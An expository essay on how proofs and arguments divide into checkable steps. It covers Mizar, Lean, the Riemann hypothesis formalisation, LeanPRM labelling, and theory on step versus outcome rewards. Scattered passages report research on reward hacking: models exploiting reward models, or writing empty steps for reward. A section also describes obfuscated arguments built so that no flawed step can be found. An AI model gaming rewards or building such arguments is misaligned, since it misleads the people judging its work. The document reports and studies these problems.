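Mizar is a proof assistant whose language resembles ordinary mathematical writing. The user states a claim, then writes "by" and the names of the premises. The designers deliberately limited which inferences the checker accepts. According to *Mizar Proof Structure*, a set of teaching notes, these inferences should be "neither too strong, nor too simple for humans to understand", and the user has to break up anything more complicated.

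*Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes what happens at each "by". The checker adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises, rewrites everything as a list of alternative cases and looks for a contradiction in each one. A claim such as 2 + 2 = 4 needs no premises, so the user just ends the line with a semicolon.

The limit comes from work on "obvious inferences" by the logicians Martin Davis and Piotr Rudnicki in the 1980s. Roughly, a conclusion is obvious if it follows from at most one instance of each premise (Alama 2012, *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*). An instance of a general statement replaces its variables with particular things.

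Suppose the premises are that Ann is older than Bob, that Bob is older than Carol, and that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. The conclusion "Ann is older than Carol" is obvious, because it uses the rule once, with Ann, Bob and Carol as x, y and z. If we add the premise that Carol is older than Dan, the conclusion "Ann is older than Dan" uses the rule twice, first to get from Ann to Carol and then from Carol to Dan. This inference is valid but not obvious in this sense, so the user has to write the line about Ann and Carol.

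*Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that inferences obvious to the writer are often not obvious to the checker, and vice versa. It adds that Mizar's method doesn't approximate either kind of obviousness well.

Mizar's developers have disagreed about the rule. Rudnicki wanted the checker to accept immediately that a certain function on the natural numbers has the natural numbers as its domain, arguing that only one substitution was possible. Andrzej replied in *Unique substitution*, a message to the Mizar mailing list, that there was more than one. He also read Davis's criterion differently, as requiring only that some substitution works, which the program still has to find. And he didn't want a special rule that might help once in a thousand inferences. What counts as a single step in Mizar therefore depends partly on how much searching its developers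 think is worthwhile.

### The same proof in different systems

Alama wrote a program that translates proofs found by E, an automated theorem prover, into Mizar. Several of E's steps often fit into a single "by" in Mizar. For example, Mizar can take one part out of an "and" statement and rename its variables in one line. But one step in E can also need a Mizar proof of several lines, so neither system's steps are always smaller.

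Other proof assistants let the user choose how a gap is crossed:

| System | What the user writes | What crosses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | A claim and its premises | One built-in checker with a deliberate limit |
| Isabelle | A claim and a proof method | The chosen method, which a tool called Sledgehammer can help find |
| Lean | A claim, or a command called a tactic | The tactic, which may make one substitution or search for a whole proof |

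Sledgehammer passes the problem to outside theorem provers. Alama describes three stages for Isabelle: translating the problem into a simpler logic, solving it there, and turning the solution back into an Isabelle proof. A better outside prover lets the user leave larger gaps between steps, so the same proof may need fewer lines after a software update.

### 17 million lines and 76,000

A proof's line count is a poor measure of its argument. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released it in Lean on 20 November 2026. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted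 a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements are identical and that six different proof-checking programs accept the shorter version.

If each line were a step, the argument would have lost more than 99% of its steps in five days. According to the Chinese press report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the long version, and the rest builds the tools it uses. The community's attempt to delete unused code removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled, so most of the reduction must have come from rewriting.

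Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one. These two editions make a cleaner comparison than the one with the original, because the same people posted both together. They wrote one to be short and the other for people to follow.

There are many other ways to count the steps in the proof. One of the checking programs went through 1,484,729 declarations in the long version. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the proof in three sentences and then maps it as 14 components. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

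People who formalise mathematics sometimes measure the expansion by the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary written one. The factor helps estimate the work of formalising a textbook. It is much less useful as a measure of the reasoning, since replacing the long Lean version with the compact one would make the factor over 200 times smaller.

### Steps that suit a student

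When the checker is a person, what they can accept depends on what they know. Introductory textbooks give more detail than advanced ones, and authors leave out references they expect readers to supply. *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation* (Schiller and Benzmüller, 2009) describes a strict standard from earlier work, under which a proof must spell out every inference and rely only on facts already stated. Even a textbook proof of a basic fact about sets fails this standard, though nobody would call its gaps errors.

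Tutors also care about step size, even when the step taken is correct, because a student who skips a step may not know how to supply it. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) reports an experiment in which 37 students wrote proofs for what looked like an automatic tutor. Four experienced human tutors wrote the replies and rated every step separately for correctness, granularity and relevance.

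In one exchange, the student claimed that there must be an x linking a to b through two relations. The tutor rated the claim correct and relevant but too coarse-grained, and asked what it followed from. The student named the definition and the earlier fact it applied to, and the tutor rated this reply appropriate. A checker that gave only one verdict per step would have had to accept the claim or call it wrong.

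Schiller and Benzmüller tried to predict such ratings. They start from a detailed proof in which each inference applies a single definition or theorem, and they class any run of inferences as too small, appropriate or too big. About twenty general features describe the run, including:

- how many inferences it contains, and how many different concepts they use
- whether the proof has used those concepts before
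- whether all the changes apply to the same part of a formula
- whether the text names the definitions it uses
- how many of the concepts the student has already mastered

The last feature comes from a simple model of the student, which the program updates as the proof goes on. So a move that needs its own line at first can later become part of a larger step.

To divide a proof, the program adds inferences to the current step until its rules class the step as appropriate. If one more inference would make the step too big, the program ends the step without it. Under one hand-written rule, for example, a step is too big if it introduces a new assumption and contains more than one inference. The right size also depends on whether the step names the definitions, because a step can be too small for a named explanation but fine as a bare formula.

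The detailed version of the textbook proof about sets has 15 inferences. Rules that Schiller and Benzmüller wrote to match the textbook's step size grouped these into 12 steps, while rules learned from a mathematician's judgements grouped them into 13.

That mathematician, who had tutoring experience, judged 135 steps from four exercises. Each step contained one, two or three inferences, chosen at random. One learning program correctly predicted 84.6% of the judgements left out of its training. Another reached 86.7% after the researchers removed features tied to particular definitions, probably because the remaining rules carried over better between exercises.

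Judging by the counts printed beside the learned rules, the mathematician called between 90 and 99 of the 135 steps appropriate, so a baseline program that always answered "appropriate" would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The learned rules do better than that, but they describe one person's standard. Schiller and Benzmüller did not examine whether different experts agree, leaving that for later work.

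### Using Lean to label written proofs

A proof assistant can also check steps in ordinary prose if someone pairs each sentence with a formal line. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, did this on a large scale to make training data for a checker that reads only prose. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof as numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a matching line of Lean.
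2. Lean checks the lines in order. The model never sees the result, so it can't repair its mistakes.
3. If a line fails, a second model decides whether the cause is the mathematics or only the formal syntax. It may repair the syntax once, without changing the mathematics. If every line passes, it checks that the sentences match the formal proof.
4. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct". The failing step and everything after it get the label "incorrect".

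From about 17,800 theorems, this gave 10,634 proofs, all labelled without human annotators. The proofs contained 152,005 steps, or about 14 each. Of the proofs, 6,370 were correct and 4,264 contained an error.

Lean sets an upper limit on the size of a step, but its acceptance alone doesn't make a step useful, so people chose the size within that limit through their instructions to the first model. Some tactics can prove an entire inequality automatically, which would leave a proof with a single step and nothing to learn from. The instructions therefore forbid using three such tactics to prove the main argument in one step. They also ask for no more than about 40 steps and warn against splitting routine algebra into dozens of tiny ones. In one short example, the model proves that 2t is never more than 1 + t² in four steps: (t − 1)² is at least zero, it expands to t² − 2t + 1, this expression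 is therefore at least zero, and rearranging gives the result.

#### When Lean rejects sound mathematics

A line that Lean rejects may still be good mathematics. In one proof, a sentence correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line cites this fact in a form that the installed version of Lean's library doesn't accept. The procedure marked this step and the two after it as incorrect.

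Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another model, Claude Opus 5, judge rejected steps on their mathematics alone. It saw 30 steps from each of six classes of error, without the labels:

| Class of the first error | Judged sound, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Formalisation: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 |
| Formalisation: misapplied theorem | 26 |
| Formalisation: other | 26 |
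| Formalisation: misused automation | 23 |
| Mathematics: unjustified assumption | 13 |
| Mathematics: invalid bound in an inequality | 13 |

In the formalisation classes, 77% to 93% of the rejected steps were sound, so the researchers dropped every proof whose first error fell in one of those classes. They kept the mathematical classes, although the judge also found 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest. They think most of these steps were correct but failed for formal reasons, and that the second model misclassified them. The "incorrect" labels in the final data are therefore still noisy. The "correct" labels look much more reliable, since the judge disputed only 1 of 52 in a separate audit of whole proofs.

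The judge is a language model that may miss errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the audit is strong evidence against treating a rejected step as an error. A rejection shows that this checker couldn't verify the step with this library and this formal line. Sun's agent allowed for this by keeping a step open until it could either verify the step or point to a specific flaw.

When a proof is unfinished, the convention is to mark its last step as incorrect, because the missing part has no text to label. One test proof defines S as the sum of some numbers and then stops, so the definition is marked incorrect even though it is harmless.

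#### One step, several checkers

Another test proof shows how checkers can differ over a single step. It concerns 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 23. Each number has a pattern that records which of the nine possible primes divide it an odd number of times, so there are 512 possible patterns. The fifth step is the claim that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The stated reason is that two numbers must match whenever more than 512 are left.

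Lean rejected the formal line, and this step is labeled an unjustified assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the entire proof. The first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged was the sixth.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the written argument doesn't justify the count. That seems too strict, because removing matching pairs until at most 512 numbers remain gives at least that many pairs. The sixth step is harder to defend. It lists the pairs by the square root of their product, but two pairs can have the same product, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The formal line for the fifth step already appears to use this list. If so, Lean correctly rejected the line, but the label is on a sentence that doesn't contain the mistake.

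Despite the noise, the labels were useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small model on their data and another on PRM800K, in the same way and with the same number of updates. On 200 held-out proofs, the first labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases and the second in 60.3%, compared with 48.2% for the untrained model. These proofs came from the same procedure as the first model's training data, which favours that model, but it also scored higher than the second on three of four outside tests.

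The exception was ProcessBench, where the model trained on Lean labels scored 74.9 and the one trained on PRM800K scored 83.0. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas the Lean labels mark the first step that isn't justified. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this disagreement about which gaps are acceptable explains most of the difference in scores, though they haven't tested it directly.

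### Who checks the checker

If a line counts as a step because a checker accepts it, the checker has to be right. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean partly address this by separating search from checking. Tactics and outside provers search for a detailed proof of the step, and a separate program, the kernel, checks that proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A bug in the search can stop it from finding a proof, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept an invalid one. The user can therefore write large steps without having to trust the tools that fill them in.

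The kernel could also have a bug, which is a greater worry when nobody has read the 17-million-line proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explain why they have full confidence in the long version. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The checks ran on an exported copy that could not execute any code hidden in the original files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also looked for unproved assumptions and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

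That last check matters because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one proof in their training data that contained this placeholder and was still labeled "correct".

So the question of who checks the checker ends with people, who have to accept set theory and agree that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts to check the statement and used programs only to confirm that the proof proves it. LeanPRM needs human judgement, or a substitute for it, much more often, because every sentence has to match its formal line. A language model makes that comparison, and no kernel checks the result.

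### What an essay has in place of a kernel

Essays have no comparable set of rules. Alama and Kahle argue that even a little practice with the usual formal methods, from Aristotle's syllogisms to truth tables, shows how unsuited they are to reconstructing real arguments. Someone who checks an essay therefore has to work out what would fill a gap and also decide whether it is acceptable. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason and then accept it. Using a second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

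Parts of an essay do have something like a kernel. A calculator can check a sum, and a visitor count can settle a claim about visits. A checker can use these more if it asks for detail wherever it can't accept a step, and splits the answer again if necessary. Schiller and Benzmüller describe proof software that already supports this way of reading. It stores a proof in layers and lets the reader move to a more detailed one on request. This takes less work than dividing everything finely from the start, although the reader still has to decide when to ask.

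In the Mill Street advice, a shopkeeper who knows that spending per visit stayed the same during the trial could accept "visits rose, so the shops earned more" as one step. A reader who doesn't know this would ask for the missing detail, which is that earnings are the number of visits multiplied by the average spending per visit. If visits rose by 12%, the true figure, the shops earned more only if spending per visit fell by less than about 10.7%. The reader can then check the calculation, look up the change in spending per visit, and tell whether the author has that figure.

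The claim that the closure would pay for itself can be broken down in a similar way, until it reaches a yearly sum that the city's accounts or tax rules could confirm. A city accountant who already knows of a suitable tax might accept the original sentence, but everyone else would still find a gap in the advice.

The recommendation also depends on the idea that a city should generally make changes that pay for themselves. Splitting this idea further leads to other views about what cities should do, which no calculation or record can settle. A checker can point out that the advice relies on this idea and ask whether the council agrees with it.

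## The whole as the unit: conversations and long documents

The remaining option is to give the whole output a single verdict. Someone who takes this view can agree that a calculation has steps and still deny that an essay or a conversation does, because the quality of one part may depend on all the others. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses factory lines and AI reasoning with the same mathematics and describes this problem in both. Some components can only be tested once assembled, and an odd-looking proof step may be valid in context. In such cases only the complete sequence is valid or invalid.

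### Two teams that dropped step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, outside specialised tasks, the team found it hard to say exactly what counts as one small step. Second, intermediate steps are hard to judge, since models may label them poorly and people can't label enough of them. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation. The team adds that these failures don't show that PRMs can't work.

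The team instead judged the final answer, using fixed rules or a model that compared it with a known answer. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, solved 39.2%. This is good evidence that a model can learn mathematics without verdicts on each step, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to write essays that way. According to the same report, having a model check answers works well when the answer is a phrase or a sentence but generalises poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. Steps are also hardest to define in this kind of open-ended work.

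In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer a question only if the given facts settle it. In one of their two sets of puzzles, sentences compare the prices of restaurant dishes, and the model must work out one price or answer "Unknown". Half the puzzles lack a necessary sentence. The researchers split the models' working at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags. To reward the pieces, they scored them with a language model, by matching intermediate values, or by entropy. None of these rewards gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either set.

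Bad boundaries were probably not the main cause, because the instructions for the price puzzles asked for one dish's price inside each pair of tags, which is a very natural step. Liu and colleagues say the hard part was designing a suitable reward for each step, and that any plausible reward was specific to one kind of puzzle.

Rewarding only the final answer didn't work on the price puzzles either. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for half the puzzles. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. The researchers then added a complete correct solution to each group, which raised accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model.

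### When one verdict is enough

A single verdict seems to contain much less information than a verdict on every step, but under some conditions the difference is modest. The main result comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider a learner with a fixed collection of outputs, each labelled only with its total reward, and make three main assumptions:

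- The total is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps.
- The true reward function is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The collection covers every situation and choice that the policy being evaluated is likely to meet. (A policy is a rule for choosing the next step.)

The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then uses them to fill in the missing step labels. With high probability, its error in estimating a policy's average total is at most a constant times

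H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled outputs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the policy makes a given choice in a given situation and how often the collection contains it. If C stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs about eight times as many labels for the same accuracy. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if the number of labels doubled with every added step.

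A learner can infer the value of parts from total scores. Suppose an output has an opening, A or B, and an ending, C or D. If A with C scores 0.9 and B with C scores 0.5, then A is worth 0.4 more than B. If A with D scores 0.6, the learner can predict that B with D will score 0.2 without having seen that pair.

This works only if the same ending can follow different openings. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so the same ending after two different openings counts as two different situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage condition then essentially becomes a condition on whole outputs, which is much harder to meet. Suppose the collection has two equally common options at each of 20 steps, and the policy always takes the first. The ratio is 2 for each choice alone, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the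 whole sequence. The theorem therefore guarantees little for ordinary text unless many different openings lead to effectively the same situation.

Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards derived from sampled continuations. If a learner rewards each step by how much better it does than the average choice at that point, maximising the sum of these rewards leads to the same best policy as maximising the original outcome, whichever policy writes the continuations. But rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can lead to a worse policy. This method uses outcome verdicts, but someone still has to decide where to divide the text, because the continuations have to start somewhere.

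### Sums and chains

How many outputs a learner needs when each gets a single verdict depends on how the steps combine. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, learning from totals alone takes about H times as many outputs as the best known lower limit for learning from step labels, where H is the number of steps. For a task of 20 steps, that means roughly 20 times as many, ignoring constants. Their hardest example has only two options at each step, and each choice has a fixed result, so the increase comes entirely from reducing the step rewards to one number. To leading order, the number of outputs needed grows in the same way if the learner is told only which of two outputs someone prefers. This is useful for essays, because a reader who can't give an essay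 a meaningful score may still be able to say which of two is better.

The result is very different if the outcome counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that there are problems of this kind in which any learner's average shortfall from the best policy is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

To get the shortfall below 1/8 with 20 steps, the learner needs more than 262,144 labelled outputs. Each added step doubles that number.

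A lock with 20 two-way switches has the same difficulty. If the lock only shows whether it has opened, almost every attempt gives the same result. If it showed which switches were right, one attempt would reveal the combination.

Such gaps can also arise in short problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of two-step problems in which the learner can choose what to try next and the reward depends on d features of the choice. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step labels, but exponentially in d with only the outcome.

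Both models describe familiar ways of judging an essay. A teacher who adds up the marks for each section is using a sum. A reader who rejects a recommendation because one step in the argument fails is using the all-or-nothing rule, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics. But all these theorems start from a fixed list of H steps, so none of them provides a way to find the steps in an essay.

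### When the effect of an early step fades

Emadi asks how far back from the end a single verdict can reveal whether a step was good. The analysis makes four assumptions:

- What comes next depends only on the content reached so far, not on its wording.
- Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, leaving at most a fraction η of it, where η is below 1.
- The final verdict depends only on the content at the end.
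- The two cases being compared, a good step t and a bad one, are the same in every other way.

If the difference between the two cases is Δ² just after step t, then at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of it remains in the verdict. (Δ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how easily samples can distinguish two distributions.) With n labelled outputs, a learner can judge steps only up to about this distance from the end:

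ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi calls this the critical horizon. For Δ² = 0.1, it comes to:

| Labelled outputs | Steps back, η = 0.9 | Steps back, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 109 | 32 |

Using a hundred times as many labels adds 43 steps in one case and 13 in the other. Sampling many continuations from the same point doesn't help much either, because they tend to contain the same mistakes. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, W continuations are equivalent to only W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 on grade-school mathematics problems, so even a very large number of continuations was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

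This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. When rewards are summed, the reward for an early step counts whatever happens later, whereas in Emadi's model an early step affects the verdict only through the steps after it. Emadi says the equivalence between the two kinds of supervision fails in this model because the coverage number grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The effect of an early error can fade for two reasons. Later steps may repair the error, so someone who only wants a good result loses little by missing it. Later steps may also fail regardless of the early one. Suppose 50 steps remain, all of which must be right, and each has a 90% chance of being right. The work then succeeds about 0.5% of the time if the early step was right and never if it was wrong. A learner would need hundreds of attempts to see the difference, even though the early step is essential.

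### Faults between turns

Another argument for judging the whole is that some faults don't lie in any one part. The obvious unit of a conversation is the turn, everything one speaker says before the other replies, but one turn can contain several utterances that do different things. Suppose a cooking assistant opens with a greeting, and in turn 2 the user writes, "Hello! I'm allergic to nuts, by the way. What can I make for six people on Sunday?" The question matters only until the assistant answers it, but the allergy matters for the rest of the conversation.

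In turn 8 the user asks for a cake without flour, and in turn 9 the assistant gives a recipe for almond cake. The quantities and the oven temperature are right. The verdict depends on how much of the conversation the checker reads:

| What the checker reads | Verdict on turn 9 |
|---|---|
| Turn 9 | A sound recipe |
| Turns 8 and 9 | A good answer, since the cake contains no flour |
| Turns 2 to 9 | Dangerous for this user |

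The checker needs the earlier turns to judge turn 9, but it can still give a verdict on that turn alone. The amount of text a checker reads can differ from the amount it judges, as in Fang and colleagues' paragraph-by-paragraph checks. The checker could also treat the allergy as a premise of every later recipe, which would link one sentence of turn 2 directly to turn 9. So the almond cake example supports reading the whole conversation, but it only weakly supports giving the conversation a single verdict.

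Other faults are harder to assign to a turn. Suppose the assistant suggests four dishes for Sunday in four separate turns, and all four need the same oven at six o'clock at different temperatures. Each suggestion is fine on its own, and changing any one of them might solve the problem. Or suppose the assistant never asks whether the guests have allergies. It could have asked in any of several turns, so the failure can't be assigned to one of them. A checker can identify both faults precisely, but only by judging the conversation as a whole.

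People who evaluate chatbots face the same choice of unit. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares methods that collect ratings after every turn with methods that collect one rating for the whole conversation. In some methods, people rate a single system on a numerical scale, and in others they choose between two systems. In one per-turn version, a paid rater chats with an agent and, after each message, picks the better of two replies from different models. The study found that each method succeeds in some cases and fails in others, and it suggests combining the benefits of per-turn and whole-conversation ratings.

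The almond cake shows one weakness of choosing between replies. If both models suggest a cake with nuts, the rater still has to pick a winner, and the record won't show that both replies were dangerous. Numerical ratings could show this, but the study warns that people may rate different models inconsistently. Rating the whole conversation has another problem, because a user who enjoyed eight good turns may score it highly despite the ninth.

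### Documents whose sentences all pass

Checking a sentence can require context without requiring a verdict on the whole text. In translation, for example, "It is broken" can become "Il est cassé" or "Elle est cassée" in French, depending on the gender of the noun "it" refers to. A checker who sees only that sentence can't tell which is right. A checker who also sees the previous sentence can usually decide, and is still judging only one sentence.

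Suppose a lease uses the word "tenant" throughout, and the translator writes "locataire" in some clauses and "preneur" in others. Both French words are correct. Someone checking each clause against the English could approve them all, but a reader of the French might think the lease has an extra party. The fault is the inconsistency, so the translator can fix it by changing either word, but only a comparison of distant clauses will reveal it.

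True statements can also mislead through their arrangement. Suppose a report on Mill Street says:

> The trial closure began in March. In April, two shops on the street shut for good.

Both sentences are true, but the two owners had announced in January that they were retiring. A reader who doesn't know this will probably conclude that the closure drove them out. A checker that scores the share of true claims gives the passage 100%, and one that judges inferences has no "so" or "because" to test. Adding the January announcement would correct the false impression, but the first checker's score would still be 100%.

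A checker could write out the suggested claim, "The closure drove two shops out of business", and find that it is false. This is probably the best way to explain the problem to the writer. But the writer never made that claim and can deny having meant it, a difficulty that also arises when a checker supplies a missing warrant. The checker would also have to look outside the two sentences to find the announcement.

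### A long argument with no step to blame

An argument may also contain a bad step that a checker can't find. Emadi points out that if each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the errors are independent. The checker should then accept each step on its own but still expect the whole argument to contain an error.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw, but nobody can identify which step is wrong. Someone who wants to persuade a judge could build one on purpose by spreading the uncertainty across so many steps that none looks worse than the others. An opponent who knows the conclusion is false would still have no particular step to challenge. Someone could even build two such arguments for opposite conclusions.

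For the 100-step argument, the minimum and the average of the step scores are both 0.99, so neither gives any warning. Emadi tested 50 chains of reasoning about grade-school problems and found that 16% had an average step score of at least 0.80 but ended in a wrong answer.

These arguments weaken the case for checking by steps, but they don't necessarily make a single verdict more reliable. A judge who reads all 100 steps at once has the same doubts about each one. A verdict on the whole helps only if the judge can test the conclusion another way, such as by comparing a forecast with what later happened. Without such a test, the judge may have to conclude that the argument is too long to trust.

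### What one verdict leaves unsaid

A writer who hears only that an essay failed doesn't know what to change, and training on a verdict about the final answer has the same problem. *VeriGate* (2026) observes that such a verdict can't separate useful steps from incidental ones, so it can reinforce shortcuts that keep accuracy high without improving the reasoning. Long inputs can also make faults harder to notice, which is a practical reason to split the inputs into smaller parts.

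Outcome rewards don't always avoid steps either, since GRPO can amount to rewarding the openings that sampled answers share. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings are common in practice and that differences in how many answers share them can distort training. They propose a correction for these counts.

Some developers combine verdicts on steps with verdicts on the final answer. *VeriGate* uses a PRM only when the final verdicts give no useful information, and uses its scores to compare steps rather than to replace the verdict on the answer. This addresses the problem seen in the price puzzles, where outcome training failed because every answer in a group was wrong. Cheng and colleagues, whose model had learned to write empty steps for reward, added a reward for right final answers, but training collapsed after 365 updates when they doubled the step rewards in this combined version.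 Doing the same for essays would require a reliable verdict on the whole essay, which DeepSeek's experience suggests is hard to get.

Another compromise is to give verdicts at intervals. Emadi defines k-step supervision as labels on steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, along with the final outcome. At k = 1, nearly every step has a label, and once k reaches the length of the sequence, only the outcome does. Emadi's analysis of where to place these checks treats each one as a judgement of the state the work has reached, so a check can cover everything so far rather than just the latest piece. To be caught, an early error then has to remain visible only until the next check.

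If every step blurs the evidence equally, spacing the checks evenly is best for the worst-placed step. With H steps and m checks before the end, the longest gap is then H/(m + 1), rounded up. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than putting the checks early, late or at random. Checks should be closer together in stretches that blur the evidence faster. The number of checks also has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the work, or the number of examples needed again grows faster than any fixed power of the length.

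The same spacing would suit a 20-turn conversation, with checks after turns 5, 10 and 15 and a final verdict at the end. Each check would test whether the conversation so far is consistent with everything the user has said. The check after turn 10 could then catch the almond cake the assistant suggested in turn 9, without anyone having to decide whether the fault belongs to that turn or to the whole conversation.

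## Whether people agree where a step ends: argumentative writing

Two people who read an essay separately should find the boundaries between steps in the same places if those boundaries are already in the text. If a rule imposes them instead, agreement should depend on the rule. The best evidence comes from argument mining, a field in which researchers build programs to find claims and reasons in text. They need people to mark up texts before they can train or test a program, so they often measure how well those people agree.

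### Five ways to divide an argument

The simplest scheme treats each sentence as a unit and assumes that it holds only one argument. Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification*. It is a sentence which grants that school uniforms may create a sense of unity but adds that they can sacrifice individuality, so it contains one argument for uniforms and one against.

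Linguists often use smaller pieces called elementary discourse units, which are usually clauses. Rhetorical Structure Theory, an account of how the parts of a text relate, links clauses by relations such as cause or condition until they form one tree, on the assumption that every clause has a place in it. Annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of marked-up newspaper articles, assume less. They mark the two spans that a link connects, such as a link signalled by "because". Laali, Cianflone and Kosseim explain in *The CLaC Discourse Parser at CoNLL-2016* (2016) that the annotation guidelines require each span to be as small as possible, leaving out anything irrelevant to the link.

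Argument components are spans of text that have a role in the argument. Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych's 2017 corpus of persuasive essays labels each component as a major claim, minor claim or premise, and also marks when one component supports or attacks another. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) applied a version of Toulmin's layout to 340 web documents, including article comments, forum posts, blogs and news.

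One of their forum posts shows why such text is hard to divide. The writer defends public schools and uses part of a sentence to mention the objection that their pupils are less educated. The writer's experience of going from public school to university takes up two sentences. The writer never states the main claim, that public schools are good, in those words. A component can therefore be shorter or longer than a sentence, and an implicit component has no boundaries.

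Trautmann and colleagues let annotators select any run of tokens within a sentence, as long as it supports or opposes a given topic. This assumes that every span takes a side on the same question.

The last scheme groups text by topic. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,231 contributions to the Grand Débat National, a 2019 French public consultation. Five annotators with a background in political science marked statements, proposed solutions and premises, and grouped them into units that each cover one topic. The parts of a unit don't have to be next to each other, and some text may not belong to any unit. This produced 2,285 units, or just under two per contribution.

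Applied to the Mill Street advice, the schemes might give these results:

| Scheme | Units | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | A sentence holds one argument |
| Elementary discourse units | 5 | Every clause has a place in the structure |
| Argument components | 5 | The author wrote down each claim and premise |
| Free spans for or against the closure | 3 | Each span takes a side on one question |
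| Topics | 1 | Text on one topic belongs together |

Under the free-span scheme, the rise in visits and the shops' earnings would probably count as one reason for the closure, because Trautmann and colleagues merge neighbouring spans on the same side. The £300,000 would count as a reason against the closure, although the writer mentions it while arguing that the closure pays for itself.

### How researchers measure agreement

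Suppose one annotator marks five components in the Mill Street advice: the recommendation, the rise in visits, the shops' earnings, the cost, and the claim that the closure pays for itself. Another annotator marks only four, keeping the whole last sentence together. Three components coincide. Exact-match F1 counts a component as shared only if both ends agree, and divides twice the number of shared components by the total number marked:

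F1 = (2 × 3) / (5 + 4) = 0.67

Partial matching is more lenient. Lequeu and colleagues divide the overlap between two spans by the length of the longer one and count a match if the result passes a threshold, such as 0.5. The clause about the closure paying for itself contains 9 of the last sentence's 17 words, or 53%, so that pair now counts as a match and F1 rises to (2 × 4) / 9 = 0.89.

Neither score allows for agreement by chance. Krippendorff's unitised alpha does, by comparing the observed disagreement over how to divide and label the text, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

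α = 1 − D_o / D_e

If annotators disagree on 12% of a text and would disagree on 30% by chance, alpha is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The version that Trautmann and colleagues use also counts agreement that a passage contains no argument.

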